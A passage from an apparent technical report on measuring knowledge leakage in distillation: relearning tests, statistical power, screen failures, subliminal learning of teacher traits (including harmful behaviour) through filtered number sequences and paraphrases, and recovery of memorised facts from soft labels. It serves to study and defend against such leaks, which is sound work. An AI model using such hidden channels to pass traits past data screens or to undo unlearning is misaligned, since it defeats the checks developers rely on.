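Questions about consequences, such as when Tovin repainted its bell tower, test whether a student can use what it has learned, but they tend to understate leakage. The student needs two premises to answer this one, the harvest date and the rule. If each premise reaches the student half the time, independently of the other, the student will have both for only a quarter of such questions, and it may still reason badly. The experimenter can check its reasoning by putting both premises in the prompt. If the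 student still can't work out the answer, 1912, its failure on that question should not count as evidence against leakage.

All these scores treat the planted answer as the right one, but the teacher may have learned some facts wrongly. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that students that became measurably more like the teacher often copied its mistakes disproportionately. In one image experiment that relied heavily on the teacher's probabilities, agreement with the teacher's wrong answers rose by about 12 percentage points over the best control, far more than agreement with its right answers did. If the teacher answers that Sarrow lost its harvest in 1916, and the student gives the same wrong year, that is good evidence of leakage. The experimenter should mark each student against the teacher's answers as well as the planted ones.

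### The relearning test

Two students with equal scores may still hold different knowledge in their weights, because some of it may not appear in their answers. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English model's probabilities on text in both languages, until the two gave almost identical outputs. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model.

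In a relearning test, the experimenter fine-tunes the student on the target domain and compares its progress with that of a model that never had the knowledge. Lee and colleagues did this for 500 steps at several learning rates and took the best result at each step, because a badly chosen rate can hide knowledge that a model has. The clean-teacher control is the natural comparison for leakage because it went through the same distillation. If the planted teacher's student needs 100 steps to reach 50% and the control needs 200, the student got a head start from the planted teacher.

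Fine-tuning a model on facts to recover its knowledge of them also teaches it those facts. Deeb and Roger avoid this by splitting the facts at random and testing only on those left out of fine-tuning. They used five groups of 157 questions, four for training and one for testing. In models from which unlearning methods had supposedly removed knowledge, they recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning had made existing knowledge accessible again, since the tested facts were not in the training groups.

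To apply this to Bresk, the experimenter could fine-tune both students on 600 facts and test them on the other 150. The test works only if the test facts can't be inferred from the training facts. The repainting rule links a town's facts to one another, so all the facts about a town should go on the same side of the split. Deeb and Roger had to filter WMDP, the test of weapons-relevant knowledge, because several of its questions relied on the same information.

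Relearning test results can also reflect how easily a student trains rather than what it already knows. Deeb and Roger note that some methods deliberately make a model slower to fine-tune without removing any knowledge, and distillation could have a similar effect by accident. The clean-teacher control accounts for this only if both students are equally easy to train. The experimenter can check this by fine-tuning both students on facts about a third country that neither teacher knew.

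### From accuracy to bits

Forty percent on a four-option test is modest, but 40% on birth cities drawn from a list of 200 means that the student knows a great deal. To compare the two, the experimenter can convert accuracy into bits of information per fact. For accuracy a on c equally likely answers,

bits per fact = log₂(c) − H(a) − (1 − a) · log₂(c − 1)

where H(a) = −a · log₂(a) − (1 − a) · log₂(1 − a) is the binary entropy, the uncertainty about whether an answer is right. The first term is the uncertainty about the correct answer before anyone sees the student's reply. The other two are the uncertainty that remains afterwards: whether the reply is right and, if it is wrong, which of the other c − 1 answers is correct. The formula assumes that errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers.

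For 40% accuracy on four-choice questions, log₂(4) is 2, H(0.4) is 0.971, and 0.6 · log₂(3) is 0.951, so the formula gives 2 − 0.971 − 0.951, or about 0.08 bits out of a possible 2. At 25%, which is pure chance, it gives zero. For 40% accuracy with 200 cities to choose from, it gives 2.1 bits, about 27 times as much as with four choices.

Bits per fact do not rise linearly with accuracy, so the experimenter should convert the student's and the control's scores to bits separately, then subtract the control's from the student's. With four answer choices, a rise in accuracy from 25% to 40% adds 0.08 bits per fact, while a rise from 60% to 75% adds 0.40.

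The figure of 0.08 bits per fact can also be too low. A student that knows a fifth of the facts perfectly and guesses the rest will also score 40%. If its probabilities show which answers it is sure of, an observer gains 2 bits from each of those answers, or an average of 0.4 bits per fact, five times the formula's figure. For dangerous knowledge, 200 facts known for certain may matter more than a slight preference for the right answer on 1,000. A report of leakage should therefore show how the gain is distributed across facts as well as the average.

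### How many questions

A student that guesses on 1,000 four-option questions will rarely score exactly 25%. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the chance variation, is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,000) ≈ 1.4 percentage points

Leakage is a difference between two scores, each with its own error, so its standard error is about 1.9 points if the errors are independent. The true leak must be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 5.4 points, for an experiment to have the usual 80% chance of detecting it with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a leak of 2 points would take about 7,400 questions. Comparing leakage between two channels involves four students, which increases the standard error by a factor of about 1.4.

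Paired tests reduce the standard error by comparing the two students question by question. This works because matched students start from the same model, so they tend to find the same questions easy and make the same wrong guesses. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, the planted teacher's student alone is right on 70, the control alone is right on 30, and both are right or both are wrong on the rest. Leakage is then 4 points. If the control scored 25%, treating the scores as independent would give a standard error of 2 points, making the result borderline. The paired calculation uses only the 100 questions on which the students differ and gives a standard error of 1 point. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that averaging several answers to each question reduces the error further. On a test of 164 questions, averaging lowered the smallest detectable difference between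 typical models from 8 points with pairing alone to between 2 and 4.

Free recall makes small leaks even easier to detect. With 200 possible cities and 1,000 people, a student that guesses gets about five right, with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, so a leak of one or two points would be visible. This is a good reason to use free recall instead of four options whenever the student can answer in the right format.

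These calculations assume independent questions, but questions about an invented world often come in groups. A student that has learned about Tovin's frost may answer five questions about it correctly. When Miller allowed for grouping in a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error tripled. The 3,036 usable questions in *FictionalQA* come from just 100 premises, so they provide less information than 3,036 independent questions would. The usual remedy is to treat the group, which for Bresk would be the town, as the unit when estimating the error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) asked each question in several wordings and estimated the error by resampling whole questions, not individual wordings.

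### How many training runs

Asking more questions doesn't remove the variation between training runs. Repeating the distillation with a different random seed changes the order of the data and other chance details, so the measured leakage changes too. If leakage varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, this variation gives a single run a standard error of 2 points, however many questions the experimenter asks. Averaging over five runs reduces it to about 0.9 points.

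Five pairs are also the minimum for a simple test at the usual 5% level. If there were no leak, each pair of students would be equally likely to favour either side. The chance that all pairs favour the planted teacher would then be 1 in 16 (about 6%) with four pairs and 1 in 32 (about 3%) with five.

The teacher also needs several seeds. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained three teachers for each setting and ten students for each teacher and method, and matched the students by starting weights and data order to allow paired tests. On the house-number images, one teacher passed on measurable similarity in most settings, while another, differing only in its seed, passed on almost none. An experiment with a single planted teacher might have produced either result.

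Scoring six rows on five measures each means running 30 tests, so at the 5% level one or two false alarms are expected even if nothing leaked. The experimenter can choose one main score in advance or correct for multiple tests, as Mason-Williams and colleagues did across their similarity measures.

### When no leak appears

A finding of "no significant leakage" is hard to interpret without the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect, because it can mean either that nothing leaked or that the experiment was too small to detect the leakage. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a paper on automated code editing, reports an effect of 27.6 points for one model, but the smallest effect the comparison could reliably detect was 34.9 points, so the experiment could neither show nor rule out a 27.6-point effect.

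The experimenter can also show that the measurement would have caught a leak. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes cases with a known effect and a comparison of two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. In a leakage experiment, the zero case could be two clean-teacher students with different seeds. For the known effect, the experimenter could train a student directly on 50 of the planted facts and check that the score rises.

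With the same method, the experimenter decides in advance how small a difference must be to count as none. If the limit is 3 points and measured leakage is 0.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.5 to 2.5, the whole interval lies within the limit, which supports the claim that average leakage is below 3 points. The student may still have learned some individual facts. On four-option questions, it gains an average of 0.75 correct answers for each fact it learns instead of guessing, so a rise of 2.5 points on 1,000 questions could mean it fully learned about 33 of the facts.

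## What gets through screened text

Planted knowledge can reach a student through screened text by three routes. The screen may miss some samples that state a fact outright. The student may infer a fact from samples that don't state it. Planting the facts may also have shifted the teacher's choice of words or numbers on unrelated subjects, so that a student trained on those choices drifts towards the teacher. A better screen would reduce leakage from missed statements and perhaps from inference, but not from the third route, because text on an unrelated subject, such as bicycle advice, contains nothing for it to remove.

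### Statements that the screen misses

Suppose 500 of the teacher's 100,000 samples state a planted fact. A screen that catches 98% of these lets 10 through. If all ten say that frost destroyed Tovin's quince harvest in 1911, the student trains on that fact ten times, which is roughly the number of repetitions at which recall began to rise in Lu and Zhang's experiments. If they state ten different facts, the student trains on each one once and will probably learn none of them.

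Repeated passes through the data complicate this count. Several of the experiments below train the student on the same samples ten or more times, so a single missed sentence produces at least ten exposures. These probably teach the student less than ten differently worded sentences would, because repetition works best when the wording changes.

Either case would barely change an average score, because learning one of 750 usable facts adds only 0.13 percentage points to free recall. But if the student answers one question with near-certainty and the control doesn't, the experimenter can search the accepted samples for statements of that fact.

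Real screens fail on particular phrasings. A word list that contains "quince" but not "the sour yellow fruit" accepts every sentence that uses the longer phrase instead, so the ten missed samples could all repeat one fact that the teacher describes that way. If the screen missed statements at random, the ten would rarely all concern the same fact, because a fact that the teacher states 50 times would get through only once on average.

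The number of missed statements also grows with the amount of text. At the same rates, the screen would miss 1,000 statements in 10 million samples, enough to state each of 100 facts ten times. If learning depends mainly on the number of exposures, a screen with a fixed catch rate protects less as the dataset grows.

To estimate how many statements remain, an experimenter can have the teacher write 1,000 sentences that definitely state planted facts, pass them through the screen and count how many get through. A 98% catch rate would leave about 20, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points on the rate. This is possible with invented facts because writing 1,000 sentences about Bresk harms nobody. It is also easier than reading a random selection of the accepted text. If 10 statements remained among 99,510 accepted samples, a reader would have to go through about 26,000 samples for a 95%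 chance of finding even one.

### Word lists, classifiers and judge models

The table below shows how three kinds of screen would probably treat four samples from a teacher that has learned about Bresk. The word list contains "quince", "harvest", "frost" and "hail". The classifier is a small model trained on labelled examples of text that states the planted facts and text that doesn't. The judge is a large language model with those facts in its prompt.

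| Teacher's sample | Word list | Classifier | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Frost destroyed Tovin's quince harvest in 1911." | Removes | Removes | Removes |
| "In 1911 the cold took every sour yellow fruit in Tovin." | Keeps | Probably removes | Removes |
| "The painters finished Tovin's bell tower in the summer of 1912." | Keeps | Removes only if its examples included bell towers | Removes if it connects the date with the repainting rule |
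| "285, 574, 384" | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |

The studies in this section don't compare the three on the same text, but Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, combined a word list with two judge models. They instructed teacher models to love a particular animal and had them paraphrase given sentences. One judge scored each paraphrase from 0 to 1 for faithfulness to the original, and the researchers discarded everything at or below 0.95. For sentences unrelated to animals, they also removed paraphrases containing words associated with the animal. A newer judge then rescored the text for the animals whose students had changed most and rejected about 2% of what the first had accepted. The researchers read the rejected samples and found no systematic change of meaning.

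A second judge's rejection rate doesn't measure how much the first judge missed. In the Bresk example, only ten of the 99,510 accepted samples state a fact. If a second judge rejected two percent of them, or about 2,000, nearly all the rejections would be false alarms, and somebody would have to read them to find the real misses.

Word lists also can't be used for some subjects. Gisler and colleagues ran a second version in which the sentences insulted the teacher's favourite animal. The animal's name had to stay in the text, so they relied on the judges and on reading. Among the samples flagged by the second judge, they found seven paraphrases that softened or reversed an insult to dolphins (0.3% of those accepted) and two that did so for eagles (0.1%). A developer screening a technical subject with many legitimate uses would have a similar problem, because the subject's vocabulary also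 appears in text worth keeping.

### Facts the student can infer

A screen normally checks one sample at a time, but the student trains on all of them together. Suppose Tovin could have lost its harvest in any of the 32 years from 1900 to 1931, so the answer carries 5 bits. A sentence saying that a letter from January 1916 mentions the lost harvest cuts the range to 16 years and supplies 1 bit. Four more hints that each halve the range would identify the year, even though no sentence states it and a judge could reasonably accept each of the five.

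To find out whether the accepted text allows such an inference, the experimenter can put large batches of it into the prompt of a capable model that never had the planted facts, then ask the test questions. If that model can answer, the answer is in the meaning of the text. Because a batch may leave out the one sentence that matters, it is also worth training a student from a different model family on all of the accepted text. Any competent model can learn from what sentences mean, whereas traces with no related meaning mostly fail to transfer between families. Gisler and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which preferences did pass between different base models through ordinary prose, but the filtered text still contained associations with the preferred thing.

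The experiments on unrelated text can't measure this route because they use material, such as lists of numbers, chosen so that there is nothing to infer from it. For a world like Bresk, whose facts are connected, inference may well matter more than anything those experiments detect.

### Subliminal learning

A student can also change in ways that no reader of its training text would expect. Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which *Nature* published in April 2026. They gave a teacher a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message, telling it to love owls. They then had it continue lists of numbers and filtered out any answer that broke a strict format. Finally, they fine-tuned the original model, without the owl prompt, on the remaining numbers and asked it about its favourite animal. They compared this student with one trained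 on numbers from the same model with no special prompt.

Gisler and colleagues report that the student of the teacher that favored owls chose them 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Cloud and colleagues found similar effects for other animals and for trees, and also when the teacher produced computer code or written-out mathematical reasoning instead of numbers. A teacher that gave harmful answers also made its student more likely to give them, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

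Cloud and colleagues found little evidence that the filter had missed references to the teacher's preference. They asked language models to classify the samples, put samples into a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the preference, and read many by hand. None of these checks reliably revealed the preference. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, also had no effect on a student based on Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. Hidden references to owls would probably have affected that student too.

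### The theorem and its condition

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains part of the effect. If the teacher and student started from the same weights, and the teacher's special training was a single small step, then a small step of training on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs were. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyses a closely related case. The argument is short when the student's loss is the squared difference between the two models' outputs.

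Let d be the teacher's step, a small change in its weights that lowers the loss L on the planted material. For some unrelated input, let J be the matrix that gives the change in each output for a small change in each weight. The step then changes the teacher's outputs on that input by about J d. To close the gap, the student takes the step

s = η Jᵀ J d

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the two steps is

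d · s = η ‖J d‖²

This is a square, so it can't be negative. Because d points downhill on L, the student's step can't raise L either, as long as both steps are small.

The same argument applies to facts as well as preferences. L could be the loss on documents about Bresk, and training on bicycle advice would still move the student in the direction that lowers it. How far the student moves depends on ‖J d‖², the squared size of the change that planting the facts caused in the teacher's outputs about bicycles. If that change was tiny, the student learns very little about Bresk from those outputs.

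The guarantee also applies only to the total loss over all the planted material. A student's total loss can fall because the student has learned that questions about Bresk tend to have years as answers, even while its loss on some individual facts rises. The theorem assumes the student matches the teacher's numerical outputs directly, but in the number experiments the student trained for many steps on sampled, filtered text, which the proof doesn't strictly cover.

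If the two models start from different weights, their matrices J differ, so the overlap is no longer a square and can have either sign. This fits the failed transfer between GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5. It also fits a result from Dubiński and colleagues, in which a letter-counting teacher had no effect on a student from another family. The student scored 9.5% and its control 9.3%, though direct training raised the same model to 80.9%.

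A shared starting point makes transfer much stronger but is not strictly required. Tang and colleagues trained many small students on number sequences and counted those that came to favour the target animal more than any control student did. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of runs passed this test, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among them. When the models had different starting weights and had read their pretraining data in a different order, 19% still passed, well above chance, but the median gain was only 0.8 points. The largest gains between different models often came after training so long that the students had become worse at ordinary language.

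If the teacher in an experiment is a fine-tuned copy of the student, the experiment will therefore probably overstate this kind of leakage for developers who train on text from an unrelated model. It is a fair test for developers whose teacher and student share a base model.

### What carries the trait

In some models, much of the signal is in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher started its answers with each number, then replaced every number in an unbiased model's answers with a random draw from those counts. This destroyed any pattern in the order of the numbers. Students of three versions of Pythia-160M, a small open model, still acquired 40% to 92% of the original preference. Students in the OLMo family acquired 5% to 36%. Earlier experiments with larger chat models found that shuffling numbers across answers removed most of the effect,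 so order seems to matter more in those models.

These findings suggest a crude defence: resampling the text until its word or number frequencies match those of an untouched model. This would help against some teachers but do little against others, and it would be hard to apply to prose without damaging the text.

Prose can pass a teacher's preference to a student even when its meaning is fixed in advance. The paraphrase experiment by Gisler and colleagues appeared in March 2026. They wrote 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes, had teachers based on GPT-4.1 nano rephrase each one many times, and trained students on 10,000 of the paraphrases that passed the screens. The control students trained on paraphrases from a teacher with no favourite animal.

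| Teacher's favourite animal | Rise in the student's preference over the control |
|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points |
| Eagle | 11.1 points |
| Owl | 3.6 points (not statistically significant) |
| Elephant | 2.6 points |
| Wolf | 2.1 points |

Two of the five preferences carried over strongly, and nobody has explained why those two did. The dolphin result hardly changed when the paraphrased sentences insulted dolphins, with a rise of 18.1 points. The rise for eagles was 12.8 points. Controls trained on neutral paraphrases of the same insults showed no significant change, so merely mentioning the animals was not the cause. Gisler and colleagues did not have people check the paraphrases systematically and can't rule out slight differences in meaning, but those differences would have to work against the plain meaning of the sentences.

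### How reliably it happens

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (September 2026) repeated the number experiment on open models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. The effect was strong in Qwen2.5-7B, weaker in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral-8B. Even in Qwen, it depended on what the teacher was told to love. After training on numbers from a teacher told to love Donald Trump, the student named him in about 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for the control. But students of teachers told to love elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did.

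To check the data, van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also found that the effect grew stronger as the numbers got shorter. They had expected the opposite, since a teacher limited to single digits has fewer choices. They suggest that a smaller set of tokens concentrates the signal.

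Qwen students trained on numbers from animal-loving teachers gave a proper one-word answer only about half the time, compared with 99% for the controls. Their other answers often revealed the preference in another form. In a leakage experiment, a student that has become worse at answering questions could similarly know more than its score reflects.

The training method matters as much as the model. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices whose size depends on a number called the rank. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect rises and then falls as the rank increases, and that it often vanishes when the test questions don't resemble the training data. The title overstates this, because Tang and colleagues also saw transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model. Still,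 in one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, transfer fell from 23.5% to under 1% when they added LoRA matrices to every layer type instead of only the attention layers. A student that shows no leakage under one training method might show some under another.

### Whether unrelated text can carry new facts

The argument that facts won't get through screened text starts from the idea that a preference for owls is a small change to a model that already has the concept of an owl. Fine-tuning shifts the teacher's weights in some direction, which also affects whatever the teacher writes. A student trained on that text can recover the direction approximately, which is enough to strengthen a disposition it already has. It wouldn't be enough to reproduce a hundred made-up digits, because most of them would be wrong.

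Some of the 2026 evidence supports this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student acquires something close to a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal activations. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how a biased system prompt changed the probabilities that models gave to thousands of samples. In eight combinations of model and trait, three dimensions accounted for between 72.5% and 90.3% of the change. A sample's apparent bias correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with the effect of training on it for one step. But when they sorted samples into groups and trained a student on each for 200 steps, a group's average bias correlated with the student's drift at 0.77 or higher. The preference thus builds up from many small effects in roughly the same direction. Unrelated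 facts probably don't share a single direction, so their effects wouldn't add up in this way.

The content that gets through also seems coarse. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students pick up the subject of the teacher's preference, such as cats, largely regardless of whether the teacher loves or hates them. A Bresk teacher's student might similarly mention quinces more often without learning what happened to the harvest.

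Screened text could in principle carry many facts. If a teacher could phrase each sentence in 16 equally faithful ways, its choice of phrasing could carry 4 bits per sentence, or 40,000 bits over 10,000 sentences. Storing 750 answers, each chosen from 200 options, takes only about 5,700 bits. But nothing in ordinary training encodes the answers in those choices in a form that a student could decode.

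Dubiński and colleagues tested this directly, using their randomly initialised neural network as an arbitrary function in place of facts. Their teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn to predict the network's four outputs from four input numbers. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered general instructions, and a filter removed digits and anything resembling the task. The researchers scored students by R², the share of the variation in the correct outputs that the predictions explain. The teacher's R² was 0.92.

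A student trained on 260,000 of the teacher's screened samples scored 0.00, no better than always answering with the average. All of its answers had the correct format, four whole numbers separated by commas, compared with 0.1% of the untrained model's. The student had therefore learned the format from the screened text but not the content. An experimenter who scored only the probability of number tokens would have reported a large leak.

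Another student, trained on the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position with the forbidden ones masked, scored 0.38. The simplest alternative, a linear formula fitted to the data, scored 0.27. On two other random networks, students scored 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the formula, so the first result was the best of three. Even so, students learned part of a function that could not have been in any model's pretraining data, which contradicts the claim that unrelated outputs can only strengthen what a student already has.

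The same experiment weakens the argument from low dimensions. A single steering vector of 2,048 numbers, fitted directly to the task, scored 0.39, so one direction can hold a lot of arbitrary content. The student's harder problem is recovering that direction precisely enough, and sampled text is a much noisier signal of it than probabilities are.

More text might make up for the noise. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues used a steering vector to make a teacher answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name, then trained a student on number sequences sampled from it. The student first followed the rule after about 3.4 million examples. It later answered in French on up to 17.0% of prompts with female names and never on those with male names. The link between the names and the language was arbitrary, as a planted fact would be, and the student still learned it from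 number sequences. But the experiment covered only one student and one rule, and the steering vector may have made the rule easier to pass on. Bresk has 750 facts, and there is no reason to think that the same number sequences could transmit them all at once.

None of these experiments tested whether planted, invented facts reach a student trained on unrelated screened text. The closest evidence is the gain on exam questions after training on number sequences, but a general skill at exams could explain it. A cleaner test would plant random pairs of people and cities and use the shuffled-answer control, so that only the pairings could explain a difference between the students. The answers should be words, because a year such as 1911 could appear in a list of numbers by chance. The experimenter should also repeat the test with much more text, since 260,000 samples would have been far too few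 to reveal the French rule.

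## What the teacher's probabilities reveal about facts the student never saw

Soft labels depend on everything the teacher has learned, so they could reveal facts that never appear in its text. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data*, Behrens and Zdeborová tested whether soft labels reveal held-out facts, which the teacher knows but which never appear in the student's training as questions or answers. They had teachers memorise lists of random pairs, trained students on the teachers' soft labels for part of each list, and tested the students on the rest.

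In the simplest experiment, the pairs were points on a flat surface, each with one of three labels chosen at random. A teacher network with 100 hidden neurons learned the label of every point. The researchers then used 60% of the points to train students and the other 40% to test them. Students trained on the labels alone got about 30% of the test points right, which is no better than guessing. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for the same points got about 50%. With 20 labels, a larger network and a temperature of 20, the scores were about 6% and 66%.

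When labels are random, a student can't work out the missing ones by generalising from the others, so any score above guessing must come from the teacher, which has seen the missing labels.

The teacher divides the surface into regions, one or more for each label, with boundaries that bend around every memorised point, including those withheld from the student. The teacher's probabilities at a nearby point depend on how close a boundary is and which label lies beyond it. A student that matches those probabilities learns similar boundaries, so it labels many of the withheld points correctly.

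### Solving for the teacher's weights

For a linear model, the student's task is a set of equations that can be solved by hand. Suppose a teacher has memorised whether frost or hail destroyed the harvest in three towns in Bresk. Two arbitrary numbers, x₁ and x₂, identify each town, and the teacher computes a logit from them with two weights:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

A positive logit means frost and a negative one means hail. The student receives the teacher's logits for Tovin and Sarrow but nothing about Pell.

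| Town | x₁ | x₂ | Teacher's logit | Cause | Given to the student? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tovin | 1 | 2 | 4 | Frost | Yes |
| Sarrow | 3 | 1 | −3 | Hail | Yes |
| Pell | 1 | 1 | 1 | Frost | No |

The two logits give two equations, w₁ + 2w₂ = 4 and 3w₁ + w₂ = −3. Their only solution is w₁ = −2 and w₂ = 3. The student now has the teacher's weights, and with Pell's numbers they give a logit of 1, which means frost.

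The labels "frost" and "hail" wouldn't have been enough. Weights of −1 and 0.6 also give frost for Tovin and hail for Sarrow, but they give hail for Pell.

The same thing happens with larger models. Take a teacher with 1,000 weights that has memorised 1,250 random pairs, and give the student its logits for 80% of them. If X is the matrix of the 1,000 inputs the student sees and z is the list of their logits, then

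X w = z, so w = X⁻¹ z

There are 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns, and random inputs almost never make any equation redundant. The student therefore recovers the teacher exactly, along with the 250 labels it never saw. This is possible because each logit is a real number, which can carry many bits, whereas 1,000 one-bit labels could not specify 1,250 random labels.

The student can also work from probabilities. With two labels, a probability p at temperature T corresponds to a logit of T · log(p / (1 − p)). The conversion needs precise probabilities. At T = 1, 98% and 99% correspond to logits of 3.9 and 4.6, so rounding the teacher's probabilities to whole percentages would destroy much of the detail the student needs.

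### When recovery is complete

Complete recovery of the withheld labels depends on two conditions. Let n be the number of memorised pairs, d the number of weights, and ρ the share of the pairs whose logits the student receives. The student needs at least as many equations as there are weights, so ρn must be at least d. The teacher also has to know the answers. By a result that Thomas Cover published in 1965, a large linear classifier can fit random labels for at most about 2d random inputs. Together these give

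1/ρ ≤ n/d ≤ 2

The left-hand limit is the identifiability threshold, and the right-hand limit is the teacher's capacity. For a teacher with 1,000 weights and a student that receives 80% of the logits, these limits divide the possible lists into three ranges.

| Pairs in the list | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,250 | Memorises them all | Too few equations, so it recovers the withheld labels only partly |
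| 1,250 to 2,000 | Memorises them all | Recovers the teacher and every withheld label |
| More than 2,000 | Gets some wrong | Recovers the teacher, including its mistakes |

Behrens and Zdeborová checked these limits on models with 1,600 weights. Students that received 80% of the logits reached 99% accuracy on the withheld pairs when n/d was about 1.26, close to the formula's 1.25. The teachers began to fail when n/d was about 1.96, close to the theoretical limit of 2.

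The two limits also cap the leak. The student needs at least d logits and the teacher holds at most 2d labels, so complete recovery can reveal at most one unseen label per logit the student receives.

A teacher with more than two possible labels can memorise more examples, but the student doesn't need more examples to recover the teacher. A linear teacher with c labels has c sets of weights, and each example comes with c logits, so about d examples are still enough. In experiments with up to 50 labels, the number of examples the teacher could memorise grew roughly in proportion to c / log c. By that rule, a teacher with 50 labels can memorise about 4.4 times as many examples as one with two, so a student could recover the whole list from a much smaller share of it.

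The derivation holds whatever weights the student starts with, whereas subliminal learning is much stronger when teacher and student share a starting point. The student can also use any 1,000 independent inputs, including ones outside the memorised list, as long as it gets the teacher's logits for them. For a linear model, the teacher's outputs on unrelated questions could therefore reveal every fact it has memorised.

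### Partial leaks and sudden ones

With too few equations, many sets of weights fit the teacher's logits. The linear students in the experiment used the fitting set with the lowest sum of squared weights, and still beat guessing on the withheld labels. When the list and the student's share of it were large enough, their accuracy exceeded 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

They could do this because each of the teacher's weights mixes information from the whole list. If a linear teacher starts with all its weights at zero and trains by plain gradient descent, its final weights are

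w = Σᵢ aᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

where xᵢ is the input of pair i, yᵢ is its label (+1 or −1) and aᵢ is a positive number. The teacher's logit for pair j therefore includes a term aᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · xⱼ) for every other pair, so each logit contains a faint trace of every withheld label. A student with m equations for d weights recovers about m/d of the signal for each of those labels, along with interference from all the other pairs. The teachers in the experiment used Adam, a more elaborate version of gradient descent, so the formula describes them only roughly.

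Networks with a hidden layer can leak more abruptly. Behrens and Zdeborová trained networks with 500 hidden neurons to sort random inputs into 100 random classes. The students could fit the soft labels in two ways, by memorising them one at a time or by matching the teacher's behaviour on all inputs. Both gave better-than-chance scores on withheld pairs. As the list of pairs grew, memorising became harder, and the students' scores fell even on the pairs they had trained on. Past a certain list size, scores on both the training and withheld pairs jumped to 100% partway through training.

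To see what the students were doing before the jump, the researchers trained other students on shuffled soft labels. They gave each input the soft label of a different input from the same class, which kept the right answer but removed the link between the input and the remaining probabilities. Until the jump, the ordinary students fitted their training pairs about as well as the students with shuffled labels fitted theirs, so they had apparently not yet used that link.

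This makes leakage hard to predict from a small trial. A trial just below the threshold would show a modest leak, perhaps one that shrinks as the list gets longer, while a slightly longer list would leak everything. Nobody has shown that large language models have such a threshold, but an experiment with several amounts of transfer data would be more likely to detect one.

The researchers fixed the teacher at 500 neurons and tried students of 100 to 2,000 neurons. In the range where leakage was partial, students smaller than the teacher did best on the withheld pairs.

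### Temperature

Most knowledge has some structure that a student could learn for itself, so Behrens and Zdeborová ran another experiment with arithmetic. The task was to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The teacher, a small one-layer transformer, trained on 3,830 of the 12,769 possible sums. Models like this memorise their training sums quickly and learn the general rule only much later, a delay that researchers call grokking. Behrens and Zdeborová stopped training early to get teachers that had memorised the sums without learning to add.

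The students were tested on sums that only the teacher had seen and on sums that neither model had seen. A student that had only become better at arithmetic would improve on both, so a higher score on the teacher's sums than on the others is evidence that memorised answers had leaked.

At a temperature of 10, students of the least-trained teacher scored higher on the sums the teacher had trained on, and with enough soft labels they got them all right. On sums that neither model had seen, they did about as badly as the teacher, even though they trained for five times as long. By copying the teacher's probabilities so closely, they had picked up both its memorised answers and its failure to find the rule.

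At a temperature of 0.1, the soft labels were nearly the same as ordinary labels, so it made no difference which teacher the students had. Students with enough examples eventually learned the rule and outperformed the teachers that had only memorised.

A higher temperature gives unlikely answers enough probability to affect training, but an extremely high temperature destroys the information because it makes all answers almost equally probable.

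A developer worried about leaking individual facts would therefore do better to distil at a low temperature. However, this loses some of the benefit of soft labels and can increase verbatim recall of training text.

### Deleting part of the table

A full table of probabilities takes up a lot of storage, so developers often keep only the most likely tokens at each position. Behrens and Zdeborová tested the effect of dropping entries by taking a network with 100 classes, setting the smallest 1, 10 or 50 entries in every soft label to zero, and training students on the result. Zeroing even one entry did serious damage when the student would otherwise have recovered the teacher completely. They suggest that keeping only the top entries may prevent students from learning held-out facts.

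That conclusion may be too hopeful, because the experiment replaced the missing entries with false ones. With 100 classes and a temperature of 20, even the smallest probability may be only slightly below 1%, but the loss pushes the student's probability for the missing class towards zero. A student whose loss skipped the missing entry would lose only one number in 100 and might still recover the teacher. In the random-function experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, students learned part of an arbitrary function from only the 32 most likely tokens at each position.

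Two further tests resemble the choice between screening text and masking tokens. In one, the researchers removed every training example of one class but left that class's entry in the soft labels of the other examples. The student still scored well on withheld examples of that class. In the other, they kept the examples and set the class's entry to zero wherever it was not the right answer. The student's score on that class dropped sharply, while its scores on the others stayed almost normal.

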